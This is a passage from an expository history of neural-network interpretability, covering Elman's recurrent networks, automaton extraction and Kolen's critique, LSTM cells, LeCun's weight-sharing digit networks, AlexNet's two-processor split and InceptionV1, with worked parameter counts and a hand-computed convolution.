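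He then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done for NETtalk. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. It grouped the verbs by whether they took a direct object.

This structure was in the templates, not in the input code, which gave each word its own unit, as Hinton's had done for people. Elman's program filled the templates with words from classes such as "human noun" and "food noun", and the network recovered much of that classification from word order. "Animate" here means only that a word occurs in certain positions. Elman quoted James McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

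Tony Plate warned that averaging alone could have produced the clusters. Hidden activity depends on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same kinds of words as other nouns, so their averages could be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all the individual occurrences, and no occurrence of any word appeared in another word's branch. This showed that the tree did not exist only in the averages, but it is weaker evidence that training created the larger classes. A comparison with an untrained network would have tested that more directly.

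Another of Elman's experiments suggests that Plate had a point about context. Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without further learning. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Its input unit had never been active during training, so the weights from that unit still had their random starting values, and the position of "zog" must have come from the words around it.

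### Following the state through a sentence

Averaging also discards the information about earlier words that the context units provide. When Elman looked at individual occurrences of "boy", those at the start of a sentence mostly clustered apart from those at the end, and the same was true of "girl".

In a network without loops, the current input fully determines the hidden activity. In a recurrent network, the activity after three words depends on all three:

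h₃ = f(Wx₃ + Uf(Wx₂ + Uf(Wx₁ + Uh₀ + b) + b) + b)

The network therefore has no single pattern for "chases". The word moves the network to a new state that depends on the previous one. Elman compared words to the numbers dialled on a combination lock, whose effect depends on the numbers before them. An investigator has to follow the trajectory, the sequence of states through a sentence, to see what the network retains and for how long.

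Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items to predict the next word in a sentence. The sentences included relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict the plural verb "feed", the network had to retain the fact that "boys" is plural while it processed a singular noun and verb. It learned to do this, and it also learned not to predict an object after "chases", because "boys" already fills that role.

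The network learned this only in stages. Elman trained it first on simple sentences alone, then on mixtures in which 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent of the sentences had relative clauses. In pilot work, networks given the full range of complex sentences from the start had failed to learn the task, so the same architecture could succeed or fail depending on the order of its training data.

Nobody can plot a path through 70 dimensions directly, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. He saved the hidden vectors h₁ to hₙ for the training set and calculated their covariance matrix, where h̄ is their average:

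C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v, and the components are ranked from the largest λ to the smallest. The position of a state on a component is v · (h − h̄), a weighted sum over all 70 units. If there were only two units and they always rose and fell by the same amount, the first component would be the diagonal between their axes and would capture all the variation. Because a component can combine many units, the method can find a distinction that no single unit represents.

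The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two paths stayed apart throughout the identical relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. In "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", where the verb follows immediately, the paths differed only at the first word.

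Relative clauses were visible on the first and eleventh components. The path through a relative clause had roughly the same shape as the path through a main clause but was shifted, and the path through a clause nested inside it was shifted again. After about three levels the representation degraded. This most harmed sentences with a clause in the middle, where the network still needs the earlier subject for a later verb.

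These pictures explain the predictions well, but they are correlational, and Elman had many to choose from, since seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs. The ranking of the components was little help in choosing because it measures how much the states vary along each component, not how much that variation affects the output. One could test the explanation by moving the state along the second component in the middle of a relative clause and checking whether the predicted verb changes from singular to plural.

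### Turning a network into an automaton

Another way to interpret a recurrent network is to replace its continuous states with a short list of discrete ones. A deterministic finite automaton has finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol. A four-state automaton can check that a string never contains three zeros in a row. Three states record whether the current run of zeros has length 0, 1 or 2, and the fourth records failure.

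Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, showed that Elman's type of network can learn to recognise the strings of such a grammar perfectly. However, the network's hidden activity also encoded the path it had taken to each state. To recover the automaton, an investigator has to group activity patterns that differ only in that path.

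Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, presented a procedure for this, which they applied to unknown grammars in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks multiply each state unit by each input unit:

Sᵢ(t+1) = g(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t))

Only one input unit is active at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix that turns the old state into the new one. In Elman's network, by contrast, a word only adds a fixed amount to each hidden unit's total input. After the last symbol, one of the state units indicates whether the network accepts the string.

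Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the extraction in detail:

1. Divide the range of each of the N state units into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of possible states into qᴺ boxes, or 64 for six units and two intervals.
2. Start from the network's initial state and feed in each possible symbol. Each new box the network enters becomes a state of the automaton, and the symbol that led there becomes a transition.
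3. Continue from the first activity vector that reached each new box. If a symbol leads to a box already on the list, record the transition but do not explore further.
4. Stop when no new boxes appear. Mark a state as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
5. Merge states that no further input could distinguish, which gives the smallest equivalent automaton.

Giles and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated grammar whose automaton they had not looked at. They trained networks with six and ten state units on 1,000 labelled strings and extracted automata with different values of q. One of the ten-unit networks at q = 2 and a six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4 gave the same ten-state automaton. Other settings gave automata that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. They correctly guessed that the recurring ten-state automaton was the grammar's own.

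The automaton also classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, whereas the networks misclassified some, though usually less than 1 per cent. This accuracy is excellent for discovering the grammar, but it makes the automaton a less faithful account of the network, because it cannot explain the network's mistakes. Those mistakes become more common as strings get longer. In Omlin and Giles's experiments, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84 per cent of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6 per cent of random strings of 100 symbols. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) attributed such failures to instability in the learned states, which the automaton's discrete states do not capture.

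### Kolen's objection

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton may come from how the observer divides the state space rather than from the network. For example, suppose a network has one state unit that starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value with each symbol, and the network accepts a string if the unit ends above 0.5. It accepts strings of up to six symbols, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

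With q = 2, the first symbol lowers the unit's value from 1 to 0.9, which is in the same box. The procedure records a loop and stops, and the resulting one-state automaton accepts every string. With q = 20, the procedure finds 11 boxes, which reduce to an eight-state automaton that accepts exactly the right strings. Both automata come from the same network, which stores a shrinking number rather than discrete states.

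Finer boxes solve the problem here, but Kolen was also concerned with networks in which small differences grow at every step. Two activity vectors in the same box can soon be far apart in such networks, so following one vector, as the procedure does, reveals little about the others. Kolen and Jordan Pollack later argued in *The Observers' Paradox* (1995) that changing how a system is observed can alter both the number of states it appears to have and the class of grammar it appears to follow.

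Omlin and Giles accepted that one network yields different automata at different values of q, and they proposed using the smallest q whose automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. In the example above, this rule would reject the one-state automaton if the training set included a string of seven symbols. But the rule selects an automaton by its behaviour, so it cannot show that the network works the same way internally.

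The agreement across networks is better evidence, because one observer's placement of the boxes would be unlikely to produce the same ten-state machine by accident at three values of q and in networks of different sizes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) returned to the question with second-order networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* and reported that they could extract rules stably.

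In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), Mike Casey proved that if a recurrent network carries out a finite-state computation reliably in the presence of noise, its states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task. The boundaries between these regions are then properties of the network, and they can be found by dividing the state space into small enough boxes. This answers Kolen for networks that compute reliably under noise. Finite testing cannot prove that a trained network meets this condition, and a network whose errors increase with the length of the string probably does not.

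Intervening on a network can provide evidence that extraction alone cannot. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) studied a transformer, a more recent kind of network, trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states. They retrained it so that certain components could pass on only vectors from a fixed list, and found that some of these vectors corresponded to individual states of the machine. When they substituted the vectors for a different state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for that state, which showed that the vectors had a causal role. However, the retraining had imposed this discreteness, and the version they analysed produced valid transitions 64 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the original.

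### The LSTM's gates and memory cells

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train to retain information for long. The effect of an early state on a later one is a product with one factor for each step in between. For a single logistic unit with a recurrent weight u, each factor is u multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which is at most ¼. If u is 2, the effect at least halves at every step and falls below one millionth after 20 steps. Backpropagation then has almost no signal for adjusting what the network stored 20 steps earlier. Elman's training method treated the context units as ordinary inputs and did not trace errors back through earlier steps at all.

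Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a remedy in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), usually shortened to LSTM. Their network keeps its memory in separate cells and controls access to them with gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. In the now standard version, which includes a forget gate added a few years later, each step computes:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

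iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell value cₜ₋₁ remains. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the proposed new value gₜ to add, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

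The important change is the addition in the fifth line. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, a cell keeps its value exactly. Along this direct path, each step multiplies the effect of an old value only by the forget gate's value. If that is 0.99, about 82 per cent of the effect remains after 20 steps. Residual networks later used a similar additive path to carry information across layers, and the state-space layers in some recent language models also carry a memory from step to step.

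Elman's hidden units all did the same kind of calculation, and any specialisation came from training. In an LSTM, the designer decides in advance which components store values and which control writing, erasing or reading. Training still determines what a cell stores and when its gates open, so the architecture shows where long-term memory is kept but not what it contains.

### Readable cells

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the activity of one cell at a time. One cell was active only inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and declined with every character until the line ended. In the models of source code, some cells tracked comments or the depth of indentation.

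To produce the quotation cell, the input gate could open at an opening mark and write a 1. Over the following letters, the forget gate would stay at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the value would persist. At the closing mark, the forget gate would drop to 0 and erase it. If the text uses the same character for both marks, the gates must also use hₜ₋₁, which shows whether a quotation is already open. A line-length cell only needs to add a small negative amount for each character and reset at the end of the line.

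The LSTM's wiring may make such cells more likely. In Elman's network, the matrix U mixes all the hidden units at every step, and nothing in this arrangement favors keeping a piece of information in one unit. In an LSTM, a cell's old value passes directly only to the same cell. Storing a fact in one cell is therefore a simple way to preserve it, although the network can also spread it over many.

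Most cells had no recognisable role. The usually quoted figure of about 5 per cent for those that did is a rough estimate based on visual inspection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this early work as largely manual, with researchers examining neurons one at a time. This method makes it easier to find cells that track something visible in the text, such as a quotation mark or the end of a line. It would miss a grammatical distinction spread over dozens of cells, like the one between singular and plural subjects, which Elman found only by combining all 70 hidden units.

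## LeCun's digit networks: local connections and shared weights

The digit networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues built in the late 1980s use the same weights at every position in an image, just as a recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step. LeCun and Bengio later pointed out in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* that a large enough fully connected network could learn to recognise a digit shifted a few pixels left or right, but would probably end up with many units that have identical patterns of weights. Weight sharing builds this repetition into the network.

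### The neocognitron's alternating layers

The design goes back to Fukushima's neocognitron, in which S-cells detect patterns and C-cells still respond when those patterns shift slightly. Fukushima took this division from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which "simple" cells feed "complex" cells whose responses depend less on exact position. He arranged the S-cells of each layer into 24 grids called cell-planes, where every cell in a plane detects the same pattern at a different position.

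Leaving out some constants, an S-cell has the output

u = φ[(1 + E) / (1 + H) − 1]

where E is the excitation it receives through its learned connections, H is the inhibition, and φ is the rectified linear function. The cell is active only if E is greater than H. The inhibition comes from a cell that measures the overall activity in the same small area, so an S-cell tends to stay silent when the area contains a lot of activity that does not fit its pattern.

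Whenever the learning rule strengthens the connections of a winning S-cell, it makes the same change to those of every other cell in the plane, which keeps their weights identical. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses stay aligned in this way.

In his simulation the planes shrink from 16 by 16 cells in the first S-layer to a single cell in the last C-layer. Each stage combines patterns detected by the stage before. For the letter A, an S-cell in the second stage might respond when the peak and the two junctions with the crossbar appear in roughly the right arrangement. The arrangement need not be exact because the C-cells in between still respond when a feature shifts slightly.

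The network learned the digits 0 to 4 after seeing each of them 20 times. It could also learn all ten digits, but then small changes to its settings or to the presentation of the images critically affected the result. LeCun kept the alternation of detection and tolerance but trained his networks by backpropagation, with the correct digit as the target. Shared weights need only a small change to the algorithm. If δₚ is the slope of the loss with respect to the total input of the unit at position p, the slope for the shared weight wₖ is a sum over all positions:

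∂L/∂wₖ = Σₚ δₚ xₚ₊ₖ

Here xₚ₊ₖ is the input that reaches the unit at p through that weight. A corner in the top left of one image therefore adjusts the same weights as a corner in the bottom right of another.

### Five networks trained on the same digits

In *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), LeCun trained five networks with different wiring on the same 16-by-16-pixel images of digits. All five classified the 320 training images perfectly, so their performance differed only on the 160 test images. The counts below include biases.

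| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | 12 units, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | 8 × 8 units, then 4 × 4 units, all locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two 8 × 8 grids with shared weights, then 4 × 4 locally connected units | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two 8 × 8 grids, then four 4 × 4 grids, all with shared weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

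Net-5 has the most connections and the fewest free weights. Each unit in its first hidden layer sees 3 by 3 pixels, and each unit in its second sees a 5 by 5 area of both grids below. Every unit keeps a bias of its own. Its connections therefore number

128 × (9 + 1) + 64 × (50 + 1) + 10 × (64 + 1) = 1,280 + 3,264 + 650 = 5,194

and its free weights

(2 × 9 + 128) + (4 × 50 + 64) + 650 = 146 + 264 + 650 = 1,060

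Only 218 of these, the 18 in the first layer's filters and the 200 in the second's, are shared. They serve 4,352 connections.

Adding a fully connected hidden layer to a network that had none raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Replacing that layer with two locally connected ones added only 1.5 points but cut the number of free weights by 62 per cent. Sharing weights in the first hidden layer then added 5.5 points, and sharing them in the second as well added another 4.4.

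LeCun concluded that a designer should minimise the number of free weights without reducing the network's computing power too much. His figures better fit a narrower conclusion, that which weights the designer ties together seems to matter more than how many free weights remain. Between Net-3 and Net-5, the number of free weights fell by only 14 per cent, yet accuracy rose by almost 10 points.

It is not certain that weight sharing itself caused the improvement from Net-3 to Net-5, because each step also added units. Net-4 has twice as many units in its first hidden layer as Net-3, and Net-5 has four times as many in its second as Net-4. Sharing made it possible to add these units without many more separate weights, but the units might have helped even without sharing. Training a network with Net-5's wiring, but letting all 5,194 connections learn their own weights, would help separate the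 two effects.

The test set was also very small, at 160 images. If a network gets a proportion p of n independent test images right, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Net-2 this is √(0.87 × 0.13/160) ≈ 2.7 points. The gap between Net-2 and Net-3 corresponds to two or three images and could easily be chance. The gains from Net-3 to Net-4 and from Net-4 to Net-5 are suggestive, since each is about twice the standard error of the difference. The gap of 11.4 points between Net-2 and Net-5 is about four times its standard error. The percentages are probably averages over several training runs, since 98.4 per cent of 160 is not a whole number of images, even allowing for rounding. Averaging reduces the variation due to the starting weights but not the variation due to the choice of test images.

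A more serious problem is that the images were not independent. The data began as 120 digits, 12 of each, drawn with a mouse. LeCun placed each drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions to get 480 images, then chose 32 images of each digit at random for training and kept the other 16 for testing. The chance that all three shifted copies of a given test image also landed in the test set is

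(15 × 14 × 13) / (47 × 46 × 45) ≈ 0.03

So about 97 per cent of the test images had at least one copy in the training set that differed only by a horizontal shift. The experiment mostly measured whether a network recognises a familiar drawing in a new position, which shared weights should help with. It is good evidence that they do, but much weaker evidence about how well they help with digits in another person's handwriting.

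*Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, from the same period, used a stricter test, with 2,368 characters from 18 people who had contributed nothing to the training set. It also varied the number of training examples from 500 to about 6,300. Surprisingly, the number and arrangement of connections had little effect on generalisation, and a large, representative training sample appeared to be possibly the most important factor. This is compatible with LeCun's findings if built-in constraints partly substitute for data. His networks had only 120 drawings to learn from, so they had more to gain from a built-in assumption that position hardly matters.

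### The zip-code network

LeCun had joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, and his group there applied the same principles to handwritten zip codes from US mail. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described a single network that learned the whole mapping from a size-normalised image to a digit. In earlier work on the same problem, the first few layers had fixed weights chosen by hand. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, called the 1989 network the earliest real-world application, to his knowledge, of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation.

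Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described a later version the same year in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. (The early papers often print LeCun's name as two words.) This version organised the hidden units into feature maps, which are grids of units that all apply the same filter, each to its own patch. Each map corresponds to one of Fukushima's planes of S-cells. The input is a 16 by 16 pixel digit centred in a 28 by 28 field, whose blank margin gives the filters room at the edges.

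| Layer | What it contains | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 4 feature maps of 24 × 24 units, each unit seeing 5 × 5 pixels | 59,904 | 104 |
| H2 | 4 maps of 12 × 12 units, each averaging 2 × 2 units of H1 | 2,880 | 8 |
| H3 | 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 units, each unit seeing 5 × 5 areas of one or two H2 maps | 32,768 | 512 |
| H4 | 12 maps of 4 × 4 units, each averaging 2 × 2 units of H3 | 960 | 24 |
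| Output | 10 units, fully connected to H4 | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | | 98,442 | 2,578 |

Le Cun and colleagues published only the totals. The figures for each layer follow from their description if each averaging map has one adjustable weight and one bias, and they add up exactly to those totals.

On average, 38 connections share each free parameter, but the sharing is very uneven. The fully connected output layer has 2 per cent of the connections and 75 per cent of the free parameters. If H1 had been fully connected to the input field, its 2,304 units alone would have needed 2,304 × 785 = 1,808,640 parameters, to be learned from 9,840 training images. The group had also pruned the design from a network with four times as many free parameters. They used Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much the error would rise without a given weight, much as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score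 does for a unit.

The network was trained on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits. After 30 passes through them, it misclassified 1.1 per cent of the training images and 3.4 per cent of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. All the test errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6 per cent. Two people who tried the same handwritten digits got 2.5 per cent wrong on average. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of the network's errors to faulty separation of neighbouring digits and another quarter to wrong labels.

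A postal service can send doubtful cases to a person. The network had to reject 9 per cent of the handwritten digits to bring its error rate on them down to 1 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is slightly too low, because the group chose the rejection thresholds on the test set.

The zip-code results show that a heavily constrained network could perform a practical task, but not how much the constraints contributed, because the paper doesn't include a fully connected network trained on the same data.

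### A convolution worked by hand

Suppose an image shows the lower end of a thick vertical stroke, with 1 for ink and 0 for paper. The filter is a 2 by 2 square with −1 in both left-hand cells and 1 in both right-hand cells, so it detects places where paper on the left meets ink on the right. The unit at row i and column j computes

y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b)

with a and b running over the rows and columns of the filter. In the top left corner of the image, both rows of the patch are 0 1, so the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step to the right, both rows are 1 1 and the sum is 0. Sliding the filter over all 16 positions gives the feature map.

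| Image | Feature map | After rectification | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 0 | 2 0 0 −2 | 2 0 0 0 | 2 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 | 2 0 0 −2 | 2 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 −1 | 1 0 0 0 | |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | | | |

The values are positive at the left edge of the stroke and negative at the right edge, where ink changes to paper. Rectification sets the negative values to zero, and max pooling then reduces each 2 by 2 block to its largest value.

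If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, each row of ink becomes 0 0 1 1 1. The 2s in the feature map move from the first column to the second, but they stay in the same blocks, so the pooled result is unchanged. If the stroke moves another pixel, the 2s cross into the next blocks and the pooled result becomes 0 2 over 0 1. Pooling therefore removes the effect of a small shift only if the response stays within the same block.

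The 1989 network had only one of these operations, convolution, in its present form. Its units passed their totals through a smooth squashing function, so strongly negative totals gave strongly negative outputs. Fukushima's S-cells had already rectified their totals, but rectification became standard in deep networks only in the early 2010s. The 1989 network also averaged each block, where later networks take the maximum. Max pooling came into use during the 1990s, although Fukushima's C-cells had a similar effect. The five networks in the earlier comparison had no pooling. Their filters moved two pixels at a time in the first hidden layer, which also reduced the resolution.

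These choices matter for a stroke one pixel wide. The row 0 1 0 0 0 gives 2 −2 0 0, and the average over a block of two such rows is zero, so the stroke is lost. The squashing function doesn't prevent this unless a bias makes the two responses unequal in size. Rectifying the responses first gives an average of 1 and a maximum of 2.

### Filters as pictures

The 25 weights of an H1 filter belong to 25 neighbouring pixels, so an investigator can arrange them in a square, colour them by value and look at them. Le Cun and colleagues printed one of these pictures between a digit and the feature map it produced. Leaving the bias aside, a unit's total input is

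w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the patch of pixels. Among patches of equal overall strength, the total is largest when θ is zero, which means that the patch has the same pattern as the weights. The picture of the filter is therefore also a picture of what its units respond to most strongly.

A hidden unit's weights form a picture whenever its inputs are pixels. Each hidden unit in the fully connected Net-2 has 256 weights, which form a picture that covers the whole image and describes only that unit. In the zip-code network, one 5 by 5 picture and a bias describe all 576 units of a feature map, and four such pairs describe the entire first hidden layer. NETtalk's hidden layer is much smaller, but each of its units has its own list of weights.

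Sharing weights also gives a unit's position a meaning. The order of NETtalk's hidden units is arbitrary, but each unit in a feature map corresponds to a place in the image, so activity in the upper right of the map means that the pattern is in the upper right of the digit. Swapping units within a map would break this correspondence, but whole maps can be swapped where the layer above connects to them in the same way.

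A filter has to be useful at many positions, which favours simple local patterns such as edges, but training determines which patterns it detects, and the wiring doesn't require them to look familiar. The experiments in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* offer some support for expecting edges, because the networks with local connections and shared weights developed feature detectors that resembled those in the visual cortex. A picture of a filter doesn't show whether its map helps to tell a 3 from an 8. An investigator would have to establish that from the outgoing weights or by ablation.

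### Filters that combine maps

The same method reveals much less in H3. The weights there still form 5 by 5 squares, but they apply to the averaged responses of H2, not to pixels. A large weight in the upper left means that the unit responds to whatever feature the map detects in roughly that area. An investigator has to interpret the H1 filter to know what that feature is, and the same picture of weights means something different for each map.

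Eight of the twelve H3 maps take input from two H2 maps, so each of their filters consists of two pictures, one for each H2 map, whose contributions are added together. A unit may be active because both H2 maps match their pictures moderately well or because one matches very well, and its output does not show which.

Each H3 unit depends on an area of 14 by 14 pixels, nearly the size of the whole digit. The H1 and H3 filters cannot be combined into an exact picture of that area by multiplying the weights through. That would work if every layer were linear, but the squashing function in H1 makes the effect of changing one pixel depend on the pixels around it. Different images can activate the same H3 unit strongly while having little in common pixel by pixel. The averaging in H2 adds to this because it discards the exact position of each local pattern.

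The number of pictures can also grow quickly. Each H3 map connects to only one or two of the four H2 maps, under a fixed scheme that splits the network into two almost independent halves. As a result, 20 small pictures cover all the weights into H3. By contrast, each S-cell in the neocognitron's second stage can take input from all 24 planes below it, with 25 connections to each, or 600 in total. With 24 planes of such cells, that one layer would need 24 × 24 = 576 pictures.

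## AlexNet and InceptionV1: deep networks with separate branches

Printing the filters of AlexNet, a 2012 network, as Le Cun's group did for its digit network, would take 384 × 256 = 98,304 small pictures for the third layer alone. As with the digit network's deeper filters, each picture would mean little on its own, so later researchers worked out what individual units respond to before trying to read the weights between them. They did much of this work on InceptionV1, a 2014 network whose layers split into parallel branches, and found that units of the same kind often occur in the same branch.

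### AlexNet's layers and parameters

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of seven such networks. The correct label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the second-best entry.

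AlexNet has the same general plan as LeCun's digit networks, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, but it is much larger.

| Layer | What it contains | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours | 34,944 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 across 48 maps | 307,456 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 across 256 maps | 885,120 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 across 192 maps | 663,936 |
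| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 across 192 maps | 442,624 |
| 6 | 4,096 fully connected units | 37,752,832 |
| 7 | 4,096 fully connected units | 16,781,312 |
| Output | 1,000 fully connected units | 4,097,000 |
| Total | | 60,965,224 |

Krizhevsky and colleagues published only the total of 60 million. The figures for each layer follow from their description.

AlexNet's three fully connected layers hold 96 per cent of its parameters. The largest has a separate weight from each of its 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 inputs to each of its 4,096 units. But the convolutional layers account for about 92 per cent of the connections, because they use the same weights at many positions. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) gives similar proportions for networks of this type, with about 5 per cent of the parameters and 90 to 95 per cent of the computation in the convolutional layers.

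A layer's parameter count is a poor guide to its importance. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, the network's top prediction was wrong for about 2 per cent more of the images, although none of these layers holds more than 1.5 per cent of the parameters. To reduce overfitting caused by the fully connected layers, they switched off each hidden unit in layers 6 and 7 with a probability of one half every time the network processed a training image. This method, called dropout, prevents a unit from relying on particular other units. It probably also makes those layers harder to study by ablation, since the network has been trained to work with units missing.

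### Colour on one processor, brightness on the other

AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor of the time, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the filters in each convolutional layer evenly between two processors. To limit traffic between them, they connected the filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 only to feature maps on the same processor. Layer 3 and the fully connected layers took input from both.

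With the maps of each processor listed together, the weights of layer 2 form a matrix with two blocks of zeros:

W = | A 0 |
  | 0 B |

If layers 2, 4 and 5 had taken input from both halves of the network, they would have had twice as many weights, an increase of 1,413,120. *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017) gives AlexNet 62,378,344 parameters, which is exactly the total for a version without the split. The split saves only a small share of the whole network's parameters, but it saves 38 per cent of the weights the convolutional layers would otherwise have needed.

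The split also had an effect nobody had designed. The filters of the first layer on one processor were mostly colour-blind and detected stripes and edges of various widths and directions. Those on the other processor mostly detected colour. A filter in this layer has three weights for each pixel, so the pixel contributes

w_R R + w_G G + w_B B

to the total. If the three weights are equal, the contribution depends only on R + G + B, the pixel's brightness. If they are 1, −1 and 0, a grey pixel contributes nothing because its red and green values cancel, while a red pixel contributes a lot.

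Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that this specialisation "occurs during every run", whatever the random starting weights, although the two processors may exchange roles. NETtalk's hidden units had no such regularity, partly because any two of them could swap places without changing the network's output. In AlexNet, a filter can swap places only with another on the same processor, because filters on different processors feed different parts of layer 2.

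The two-processor network's top-five error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the one-processor network's, but the one-processor network had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, so the experiment does not show whether the split improved accuracy. Testing the split itself would have required a full-size network in which every filter could receive input from both halves.

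### InceptionV1's four branches

Memory limits forced the split in AlexNet, but the branches of InceptionV1 were deliberate. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network, also called GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. Szegedy and colleagues wanted sparse connections between feature maps, partly because a theoretical result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that grouping units whose activity is correlated could produce a good sparse network. But processors handle irregular sparse connections very inefficiently, so Szegedy and colleagues compromised by placing several small, dense groups of filters side by side.

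The network contains nine modules, and each one passes its input through four branches:

- a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the maps at a single position
- a 1 × 1 convolution followed by a 3 × 3 convolution
- a 1 × 1 convolution followed by a 5 × 5 convolution
- max pooling followed by a 1 × 1 convolution

The module then stacks the maps from all four branches, and every branch of the next module receives the whole stack as input. Within a module, however, a unit in the 5 × 5 branch receives no input from the 3 × 3 branch.

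The 1 × 1 convolutions in front of the larger filters reduce the number of weights and the amount of computation. The first module, which interpretability researchers call mixed3a, receives 192 maps, and its 5 × 5 branch produces 32. A direct 5 × 5 convolution would need 192 × 32 × 25 = 153,600 weights. The network instead uses 1 × 1 convolutions to reduce the 192 maps to 16 and applies the 5 × 5 filters to those, which takes 192 × 16 + 16 × 32 × 25 = 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

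InceptionV1 also avoids AlexNet's huge fully connected layers. It averages each of its last 1,024 maps over the whole image, a step called global average pooling, and connects the resulting 1,024 numbers to the 1,000 outputs. Without the averaging, each output would need a separate weight for each of the 7 × 7 positions in every map, or 50 million weights in all. Szegedy and colleagues said their network has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but the parameter counts in their table add up to about 7 million, which is closer to nine times fewer. They also warned that the network's success did not prove the reasoning behind its branches right.

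### Pictures of what excites a unit

The colour split was easy to see because AlexNet's first layer reads pixels, so its weights are already pictures. A unit further up needs another method. Feature visualisation searches for an image x that makes a chosen unit j as active as possible:

x* = argmax [aⱼ(x) − λR(x)]

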